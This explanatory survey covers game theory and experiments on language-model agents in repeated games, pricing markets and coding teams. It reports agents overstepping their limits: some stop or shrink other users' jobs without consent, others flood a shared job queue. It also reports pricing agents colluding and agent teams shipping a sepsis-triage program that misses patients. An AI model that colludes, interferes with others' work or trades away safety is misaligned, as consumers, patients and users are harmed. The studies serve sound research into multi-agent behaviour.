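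Developers also need to test their agents with other companies' models, and to repeat the tests when either side changes. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to signal "cat", while Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in every test game. An update to one company's model can therefore break its coordination with another company's model, even if that model hasn't changed.

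## Tests of language models in repeated games and markets

Agents that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other, so outcomes that would fall apart in a single meeting can become stable.

### The folk theorem

The *folk theorem* is a family of results about which outcomes a repeated game can have in equilibrium. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for games in which some joint action would earn every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. If the probability δ of another round is high enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium that gives everyone the higher payoffs. The threats to punish deviation are credible because carrying them out is also an equilibrium.

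The proof uses the *grim trigger* strategy, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5. Against a grim-trigger player:

- Always cooperating earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).
- Defecting from the start earns 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2. The result is the same if δ is a discount factor. No punishment is harsher than permanent defection, so no strategy can sustain cooperation in every round when δ is below 1/2.

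The players also must not know which round is the last. If they did, nobody could punish a defection in that round, so both would defect. The same reasoning would then apply to the round before, and so on back to the start. This argument is called *backward induction*.

Collusion between sellers works the same way. In a simulated market that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave to pricing agents, two sellers at the one-shot equilibrium charge 1.47 and earn 22.3 each per period. If both charge the monopoly price of 1.92, they earn 33.8 each. A seller whose rival charges 1.92 does best by charging about 1.66, which earns 41.2. If undercutting brings back the equilibrium price forever, the monopoly price is stable when

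δ ≥ (41.2 − 33.8) / (41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.39

But constant defection and competitive pricing are still equilibria too. The theory therefore can't predict which outcome language models will reach.

### Measured regret

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models keep their regret low enough for average play to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. In each round, a model chose probabilities for two actions and then saw the loss from each. The losses were random, followed a trend, or rose and fell in a wave. In other tests, several models played a game together, and each saw what its own actions would have earned but not the payoff table.

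If total regret after t rounds grows like t^β with β below 1, average regret shrinks toward zero. Over 500 rounds of random losses, GPT-4o had a β of about 0.85, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for a standard algorithm related to multiplicative weights. Playing ten times as many rounds reduces average regret by 29% at a β of 0.85 and by 60% at 0.60. GPT-4o saw only running totals in these runs. In shorter runs with the full history, GPT-4 sometimes had less regret than the standard algorithms. Regret also grew slowly in most of the games tested, which included six classic two-player games and 100 random games with three or four players.

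Park and colleagues then found two simple tasks in which GPT-4's regret seemed to grow in proportion to the number of rounds:

- **A noisy alternating pattern.** The better action switched every round, and the losses were slightly random. GPT-4 had handled a similar pattern without noise easily.
- **An adversary.** After seeing the model's probabilities, the adversary gave a loss of 10 to the action that the model favored and 0 to the other. A player that always commits to one action loses 10 per round, while the better fixed action would have lost at most 5 on average. Avoiding regret requires staying close to even odds.

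Their remedy, the *regret loss*, trains a model directly to reduce its regret over many sequences of losses, without labels for the correct actions. They proved that this training can produce a known no-regret algorithm in a network with a single attention layer. The regret of networks trained this way also grew slowly on both tasks where GPT-4 failed.

These measurements are out of date because they used models that are several generations old. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) still describes regret minimization as an unsolved problem for current language models, and extends the training method to swap regret. But it analyzes a one-layer network, so it doesn't update the figures for the leading models.

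### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Early results differed a lot between models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round games in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as people typically do. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) found that after the other player defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even if that player went back to cooperating.

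This resembles grim trigger, but a strategic player would also consider how likely the game is to continue. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an earlier study found that GPT-4 did not respond to changes in that probability.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance of the game ending after each round. The payoffs were the same as in the example above, so cooperation is sustainable only if this chance is at most 50%, and they tested values on both sides of that threshold. Their tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. Strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. The table shows how often the more advanced models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, cooperated.

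| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | GPT-4o mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2 | 95.7 |

Gemini responded as the theory predicts, while GPT-4o mini cooperated most when cooperation was least sustainable. In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16 out of 24, and GPT-4o mini died out. The researchers ran each tournament only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the large gap in the last row.

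Newer models still differ in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Across four generations, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while that of Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Anthropic's leading models cooperated 57% of the time even in the last round of fixed-length games, where backward induction predicts no cooperation. The newest Google models cooperated until punishment was no longer possible and then defected.

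### CoopEval and ways to sustain cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas. In a single round with no way to enforce cooperation, the modern models almost always defected. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. The researchers then added mechanisms that can each make cooperation an equilibrium:

- **Repetition.** The same players continue with probability 0.8 and see the last three rounds.
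- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's record. In one version they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them, under rules that everyone knows. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what they do.

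In the prisoner's dilemma given to the models, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector transfer 2 to its partner. The defector then keeps 1 and the partner gets 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The models had to propose the contracts and mediators themselves and vote on them.

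The table gives average payoffs, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulated selection process in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
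| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in theory, so the differences come from how the models played. Contracts probably did best because a good contract removes the need to predict what other players will do. Reputation requires players to judge strangers by their records, and the models did this badly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record.

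Selection raised cooperation because it removed models that played badly under each mechanism, mostly GPT-4o and Qwen-30B. But the pool was limited to six fixed models, and a new model built to exploit the others might change the result.

Cooperation under repetition didn't depend on whether δ was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The threshold in this prisoner's dilemma is also 1/2, so a grim-trigger player would cooperate at all three values, and the result doesn't show that the models failed to think strategically. Testing the theory requires values of δ on both sides of the threshold, as in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments.

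### Pricing agents

The agents in Fish and colleagues' market set prices for 300 periods. Each saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and could leave itself notes to read in later periods. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

Pairs of GPT-4 agents charged more than the equilibrium price, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected how much more. They earned close to monopoly profits when the prompt repeated the importance of profit, and charged 1.69 on average when it mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Adding that earlier profit is better than later profit left the average price at 1.69, although caring less about the future should make collusion harder to sustain. But the instruction was vague and may not have implied a discount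 factor δ below 0.39.

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, both still well above 1.47.

To find out why, the researchers reset old runs to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting the rival lowered it by 0.038. The agents' written plans therefore affected their prices. These effects are small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.92, so worry about price wars explains only part of the result.

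The agents also punished price cuts, but only mildly. Under the profit prompt, when a rival lowered its price by 0.10, the agent lowered its own by about 0.01 on average in the next period. At that rate, a seller that undercut the monopoly price by 0.26 would face a responding cut of only 0.03, which would hardly deter it. Either the agents respond more strongly to large cuts than this average suggests, or they keep prices high without needing a threat. In the second case, the folk theorem would show that their prices could be stable, but not why the agents set them.

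Theory also predicts that collusion gets harder with more sellers. If n sellers offer identical products and the cheapest gets every customer, each earns 1/n of the monopoly profit by colluding, while one that undercuts takes nearly all of it for one period. Collusion then requires a discount factor δ of at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a matching pattern, with prices 36% above the competitive level for three patient agents, 11% for four and 3% for five. Pairing language models with Q-learning agents eliminated collusion. However, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that agents like those of Fish and colleagues kept prices high even in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer.

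In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid identical wholesale prices and each tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny using a public listings board.

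Anthropic calls both cases collusion. The private agreements clearly were, but matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with the same wholesale price would also charge the same under perfect competition. Prices well above wholesale would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic doesn't report the size of the gap for the version without direct channels. Even so, the experiments of Fish and colleagues show that banning private messages is not enough to prevent collusion.

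### Games between copies of one model

The similarity of the agents in Anthropic's pricing game may partly explain why they matched prices. Anthropic also had agents play an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which greatly reduced their rewards.

Anthropic attributes this to how alike its agents are when they share a model and have similar contexts. This similarity can defeat a plan to defect just before everyone else, because the plan works only if the partner reasons differently. With the payoffs above, an agent that defects alone earns 5, but if its partner is a copy with the same plan, both earn 1.

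Similarity between players can also support cooperation. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told models how similar the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma was to them. Most models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

A simple calculation gives a similar threshold. Suppose a player treats the similarity score s as the probability that the other makes the same choice. With the payoffs above, cooperating earns 3s on average and defecting earns s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating is better when s is above 5/7, or 71%. This reasoning is invalid in standard game theory, because a player's choice doesn't affect the other's, and defecting earns more whatever the other does. But the standard analysis also assumes that players choose independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model.

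The models may not have been calculating, since the mere mention of similarity seems to have been enough to make some of them cooperate. Gemini, Grok and Qwen-30B also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available.

### Learned strategy or imitation

The dispute about the naming game in the previous section arises here too. Language models are trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat and price wars, so their play could reflect a general ability to work out good strategies or reproduce what people write about these games.

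Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were reasoning, because no text describes tournaments against these particular opponents and the models discussed the horizon and the other player in their explanations. Gemini's shift at a 75% chance of ending supports this view. But the models could also have learned from textbooks that cooperation is unwise when a game is about to end, and the tournaments used the textbook payoffs. The explanations may also have accompanied the choices without causing them. The pricing experiment gives better evidence that what a model writes affects its choices, since replacing the notes changed the price, but it doesn't show where the concern about price wars came from. Fish and colleagues consider it plausible that published documents about antitrust, including their own paper, influence pricing agents.

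A more direct test removes the games' familiar names. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B answered perfectly on well-known games but did poorly on random zero-sum games given only as tables of numbers. The next table shows how often the best of four answers was close to an equilibrium.

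| Method | 2×2 games (%) | 3×3 games (%) | 5×5 games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34 | 18 | 2 |
| Always randomizing evenly | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| Single action with the best worst case | 72 | 74 | 28 |
| Model trained on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games | 100 | 97 | 61 |

The untrained model did worse than a simple rule, and showing it three solved examples reduced its success on 2×2 games to 10%. This strongly suggests that it was relying on recall. After training, it had learned a method that also worked on larger games, so such models can be trained to do more than recall. The study used a small model and a strict answer format, so it provides little evidence about what the leading models can do.

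Researchers can also invent a game and move its payoffs across a calculated threshold. Malenfant did this with the query game described earlier, by varying each model's share of the team's reward. Across nine query costs, the share at which GPT-5.6 Sol switched its choice differed from the calculated threshold by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Memorized advice about famous games can't explain this precision. However, the partner was scripted, so the models only had to compare payoffs, not predict another strategic player.

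Prediction seems to be harder. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that models matched the best classic strategies in a tournament against 240 such strategies, but adapted more slowly than people when an opponent changed its strategy during a game. In a case from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model facing tit-for-tat correctly considered that strategy early in its reasoning, but then kept returning to the idea that its opponent was exploiting it, and defected. The researchers also examined the model's internal activity and found concepts related to exploitation about 3% of the way through. The model had learned the relevant strategy in training but failed to use it, so familiarity with game theory doesn't guarantee good play even in a textbook game.

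## Controlled experiments on language-model teams at work

Most deployed teams write software, search for information or handle requests. These tasks rarely have a known solution to measure results against, so researchers compare a team with a single agent on the same tasks. An ideal single controller does at least as well as any team, so a team can outperform a real single agent only where that agent falls short of the ideal.

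### How much time a team can save

A real agent needs time to do everything itself. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers have used since the 1960s to judge parallel machines, gives the most that extra workers can save. If a share p of the work can run in parallel on n agents, the speedup is at most

1 / [ (1 − p) + p/n ]

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 minutes and 90% of it can run in parallel. Ten agents need 10 minutes for the serial part and 9 for the rest, so the job takes 19 minutes and the speedup is about 5.3. A hundred agents need 10.9 minutes, a speedup of about 9.2. The speedup stays below 10 however many agents are added.

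Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, which appeared in *PNAS* in November, tested teams of up to five copies of one model on coding tasks. The tasks differed in how much of the work could run in parallel, which gives these limits:

| Parallel share | 2 agents | 5 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.82 | 3.57 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
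| 20% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, teams gained most on parallel work and little on serial work, as the law predicts. When the agents had to divide the tasks among themselves, the typical team was slower than one agent, and the loss was greatest on highly parallel work.

| Median | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents choose their own tasks |
|---|---|---|
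| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Average wait for the slowest agent, in seconds | 2.64 | 1.42 |

Agents that chose their own tasks edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' finished files, and started functions before the ones they depended on. Fixed assignments eliminated these conflicts, but one slow agent held up everyone else because no other agent could take over its task. Mieczkowski and colleagues call the fixed design centralized, but no orchestrator managed the work in progress, so the experiment provides little evidence about orchestrators that become overloaded.

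Dividing up tasks is an equilibrium selection problem. Any division in which each agent takes a different task is an equilibrium, and the agents have to settle on the same one. If five agents each pick one of five tasks at random, they all pick different tasks only 4% of the time, and on average 1.6 tasks have no taker. Assigning tasks in advance solves this problem, as a mediator does in a correlated equilibrium. The analogy is loose because these agents could discuss who should do what. But the discussion took time, and self-organizing teams sent more messages and had more rounds in which agents talked without finishing anything. The number of pairs that may need to talk grows from 10 with five agents to 45 with ten.

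Even when the work was divided well, teams with fixed assignments used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent on mostly serial tasks and worked only 1.13 times as fast. The researchers specified in advance which functions depended on which. In most real projects, agents have to discover these dependencies as they work, so assigning tasks well would be harder.

### When a team gives better results

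Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, asked whether teams also produce better work. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents whose outputs a program combines, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debate as equals, and a mixture of the last two. They tested 260 combinations across nine models and six benchmarks. The team and the single agent could take the same total number of steps, so each team member got fewer. Most of the training experiments described earlier lacked such a control.

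The table shows how far the worst and best kinds of team differed from the single agent, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks with many tools | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

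In financial analysis, agents could research different aspects of a question in parallel, and success rose from 35% to 63% under an orchestrator. The planning tasks had little work to divide. To craft one item, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it in three turns. An orchestrator gave the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although any one agent could have seen both. This split created private information, and the team used up its steps sharing it.

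Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), reports that this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of the combinations on two further benchmarks. It calls the threshold a practical rule rather than a universal law, which seems right because the full statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance.

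The same study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for agents with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks fail. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

A newer comparison, Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), goes against the 45% rule. It had two models each build 50 web applications, either alone or as a lead with up to five helpers at a time. The score is the share of tests the finished application passed.

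| Model and reasoning effort | One agent | Cost per app | Team | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | $1.22 | 84.9% | $3.07 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | $4.82 | 90.4% | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | $4.08 | 91.2% | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | $23.77 | 93.2% | $122 |

Only the gain for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant, and that model already scored 77.6% alone, far above the threshold. But the team cost 2.5 times as much as the single agent, whereas Kim and colleagues had held the number of steps equal. At maximum effort, a single GPT 6 Sol agent scored higher than the medium-effort team, though it cost 1.6 times as much as the team and took three times as long.

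The two leads also divided the work differently. Sol's lead started helpers in parallel within minutes, and at maximum effort its team finished in 28 minutes instead of 38. Opus's lead usually wrote down how the parts would fit together before sending out builders and testers in successive waves. At maximum effort its team took 174 minutes, while a single agent took 75. So the share of a job that runs in parallel depends on the orchestrator as well as the task.

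How researchers run a comparison can matter as much as the team's design. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six kinds of team with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using the same model, tools and answer format throughout. At most one team did better than the single agent, and the other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower. The model was GPT-4.1, which is now old.

On very hard problems, organization seems to matter more. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a collection of research-level mathematics. Independent agents solved 8 problems (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and an organization that worked in phases solved 18 (78%). With so few problems, either gain of five could be chance, but the full gain of ten is unlikely to be.

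The phased organization looked for alternative approaches and had a team check each promising answer. This was meant to counter what Lattimer and colleagues call *idea basins*, in which a group settles on one line of reasoning and stays there. The stag hunt, where learners can get stuck at the worse equilibrium, is similar but only an analogy. No agent here would lose by trying another approach alone, so the group is stuck because of how its members search, not because of their incentives. In another task, the researchers organized the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure scored up to 13 points higher, but which one was better depended on the task.

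### Facts that only one agent knows

Psychologists use *hidden-profile* tasks to test whether group members share facts that only one of them knows. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Ana and Ben. All four know the same three strengths of Ana, and each also knows one strength of Ben that the others don't. Each agent therefore knows three strengths of Ana and one of Ben, but together they know four of Ben.

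Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks of this kind, in which they discussed two options and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case. The other models' groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because the facts everyone shared pointed to the wrong answer.

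This experiment fits the theory of private information more closely than any other in this section. The agents had a common goal, different observations and free communication, so the best joint policy is for every agent to list what it knows before they all vote. The shortfall comes entirely from how the agents communicated. Some facts may never have come up, and others may have come up without changing anyone's mind, but the votes alone don't show which was more common. Following the majority, which helps populations agree on an arbitrary convention, is harmful here because the majority starts out wrong.

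Making agents believe every lone report would help them with hidden facts, but it would not be a safe remedy because they would do worse with liars. In another experiment, an agent had to make decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle notice contradictions. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

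### Many agents in one codebase

In the hidden-fact tasks, the group produced a single vote. Larger software projects require a long series of decisions that depend on one another. Anthropic let swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers tracked two measures:

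- **Merged work** is the share of pull requests (proposed changes) that made it into the main version of the code.
- **Code sharing** is 0 for an agent that wrote all of its files alone, and close to 1 for an agent that mostly made small additions to files written by others.

As swarms grew, the share of merged work fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but the typical agent hardly touched other agents' files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high share of merged work with relatively high code sharing.

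When agents keep to separate files, the team problem becomes close to a set of single-agent problems, one of the cases Liu and Zhang showed to be tractable. In their theorem, however, the reward also splits into separate parts, whereas the quality of a game depends on how its parts work together. All the swarms produced bad games, with confusing interfaces and rules that were hard to learn. Merged work therefore measures how orderly the teamwork was, not how good the product was.

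Giving the swarm a set of roles or a chief executive made little difference. Assigning work had helped a lot in Mieczkowski and colleagues' tasks, but there the researchers knew every function and its dependencies beforehand. Agents given a job title such as "core programmer" still have to work out most of how to divide the work.

Copies of one model also made the same arbitrary choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together each created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop".

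Swarms do better when the agents don't rely on one another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a forum for coordination and a separate agent to judge the findings. With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents assigned to specific parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the assigned code. Within that code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The swarm's advantage came largely from its freedom to choose where to look, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this freedom from that of coordination.

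Merged changes and a team's total don't show how much each agent contributed. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this problem using a role-playing game where 3 to 20 agents with different abilities work together for more than 50 rounds. The researchers trace which actions led to which later ones and calculate the share of the team's effort that contributed to the result. This doesn't fully assign credit, because an action can contribute to a result that the team would have reached without it. The best of the four models tested completed 52% of the tasks.

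### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Dividing a project into modules can also leave nobody checking the finished system. Anthropic had earlier reported that teams of agents find more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent does. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

In the main task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient, while a budget of $1,000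 per patient pays for treating only 14, or half the cases.

In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager divided it into eight modules and gave each to a coder. The safety score is the percentage of sepsis cases that the program caught.

| Model | Team's safety score compared with a single agent's |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
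| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 |

The more capable models had larger gaps on this task, but not on every task. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models lost 12 to 17. A developer can't predict how a team will behave from how the same model behaves alone, or from how the team behaves on another task.

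Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap in the sepsis task to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. The single agent's advantage, averaged over the models, was 24 points. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, it was 4 points and not statistically significant.

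That analysis has a weakness. The language model that labeled the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. The interventions provide better evidence because the researchers changed one feature of the team and observed the results:

| Change to the team | Effect in the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| A written safety specification and one coder in charge of safety | Closed the gap for every model |
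| One coder in charge of safety | Worked for three of the five models |
| A written safety specification | Small and inconsistent gains |
| Group chat | Partial gains for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 |
| Reviewing one another's work, with or without a focus on safety | Did not close the gap |
| Making every coder responsible, or sending all concerns to the manager | Did not close the gap |

The coder in charge of safety could change any file, whichever module a problem came from. Making one agent responsible worked better than making all eight responsible. The *volunteer's dilemma*, a model from game theory, has the same pattern. Suppose every agent gains 1 if at least one checks, and each agent that checks loses 0.1. An agent on its own will always check. If eight agents decide independently and all use the same strategy, in equilibrium each checks 28% of the time, and 7% of the time nobody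 does. Naming one agent selects an equilibrium in which the check always happens.

This is only an analogy, because the coders had no rewards of their own and so gained nothing by leaving the work to others. They mostly kept to their assigned tasks. The manager's instructions are easier to describe as incomplete prescriptions, in the sense of the common-information method, because they specified what to build but not what to do if the finished program missed sick patients.

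The result is less clear in other tasks. In the recommender task, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. When teams wrote consulting proposals, an ethics lead with authority over the team raised the ethics score of Opus 4.1's teams above the single agent's, but most other models had only small gaps to begin with. All the models came from Anthropic.

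### One agent per user

The coders all had the same goals. Agents that share a calendar or a budget often work for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that serves everyone, which they call a coordinator, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. They used four settings:

- Researchers share an overnight token budget that is too small for all their jobs.
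- Programmers need to merge bug fixes before a release but share one or two machines for testing.
- Patients with urgent problems call a fully booked clinic, which has to move routine appointments to fit them in.
- Friends or travelers place a group order or book a trip together.

The table gives results for teams whose members could send messages, with Claude Opus 5 listed first and Claude Sonnet 5 second. The budget and release scores are percentages of the best possible result. The clinic score is the percentage of cases in which both the urgent and the displaced patient got a suitable appointment.

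| Setting | Coordinator | One agent per user | The same with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64, 32 | 30, 12 | – |
| Software release | 92, 93 | 81, 78 | 97, 97 |
| Clinic | 84, 74 | 71, 65 | 95, 92 |

In the group orders, the coordinator honored a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The token budget problem combined private information with a choice among equilibria, because each agent knew only how important its own user's jobs were and many plans could have fit the budget. In one scenario, four users' jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% (about 2.6 agents) to 10% (about 1.6). GPT and Qwen agents were bolder, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent 4 to 7 times per run. Runs with such interference usually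 scored higher, so the group's score can improve at the expense of individual users.

Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved every team, even when the leader could only give advice. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. In the software release, teams had merged the more valuable fix first in at most 49% of pairs, no better than a random order. Telling everyone the release manager's priorities and having a leader drop the least important fix at the start raised that share to 97%, though this result comes from only five runs per scenario.

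Although these settings look like social dilemmas, the scores don't show that selfishness caused the losses, because nobody measured whether any agent could have served its own user better by acting differently. Agents that did nothing were also hardly pursuing their users' interests. In an experiment by Anthropic that comes closer to the theory, agents that shared a job queue each checked it up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, 2.4 million requests resulted in 117 accepted jobs. Anthropic also found that agents with incompatible instructions often escalated the conflict, though some later agreed on a truce.

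Missing information doesn't explain every failure in the clinic. In some scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls to different agents. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed to book such a patient in time, some agent had all the facts by the end. Many of these patients got a later date because the agents hesitated to move a routine appointment. The team did better than the coordinator once its agents were instructed to insist on a same-day visit, act on news from other callers and book before ending the call, but the coordinator had no such instructions.

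Clinic teams of Opus 5 agents also did better without messages, succeeding in 81% of cases compared with 70% when they could send them. A message channel would never make an optimal team worse. The agents without messages could still read shared patient notes, which may have been enough for them to coordinate.

In the group orders, by contrast, the agents needed messages but often acted before reading them. The special request had been sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of runs, but it was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. The request does not become common information until the agent reads it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, 73% of Opus 5's failed orders and 62% of Sonnet 5's succeeded, compared with 46% and 30% when the agents simply tried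 again. Letting only a leader check out did no better than trying again, because a leader can also order before reading its messages.

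## Observations of deployed agent systems

Controlled experiments are limited to tasks that researchers can repeat many times. Deployed systems and single projects that run for days show how teams handle longer, messier work, but there is rarely a comparable run without a team.

### Three designs and what they avoid

An orchestrator with workers is the most common starting point. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a commercial product in which one agent plans the research from a user's question and then creates other agents that search in parallel. In a second design, peer agents share a board or repository and choose their own work. In a third, the fixed pipeline, the developer sets the agents' roles and their order in advance. ChatDev, for example, imitates a software company whose agents design, write and test a program in turn.

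| Design | Who divides the work | What the agents no longer have to solve | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with workers | The orchestrator | Choosing among equilibria | Private information, and the orchestrator's own mistakes |
| Peers on a shared board | The agents, by claiming tasks | Guessing what others are working on, if everyone reads the board | Who takes which task, and who checks the whole |
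| Fixed pipeline | The developer | Choosing roles and acting simultaneously | Early errors that later stages build on |

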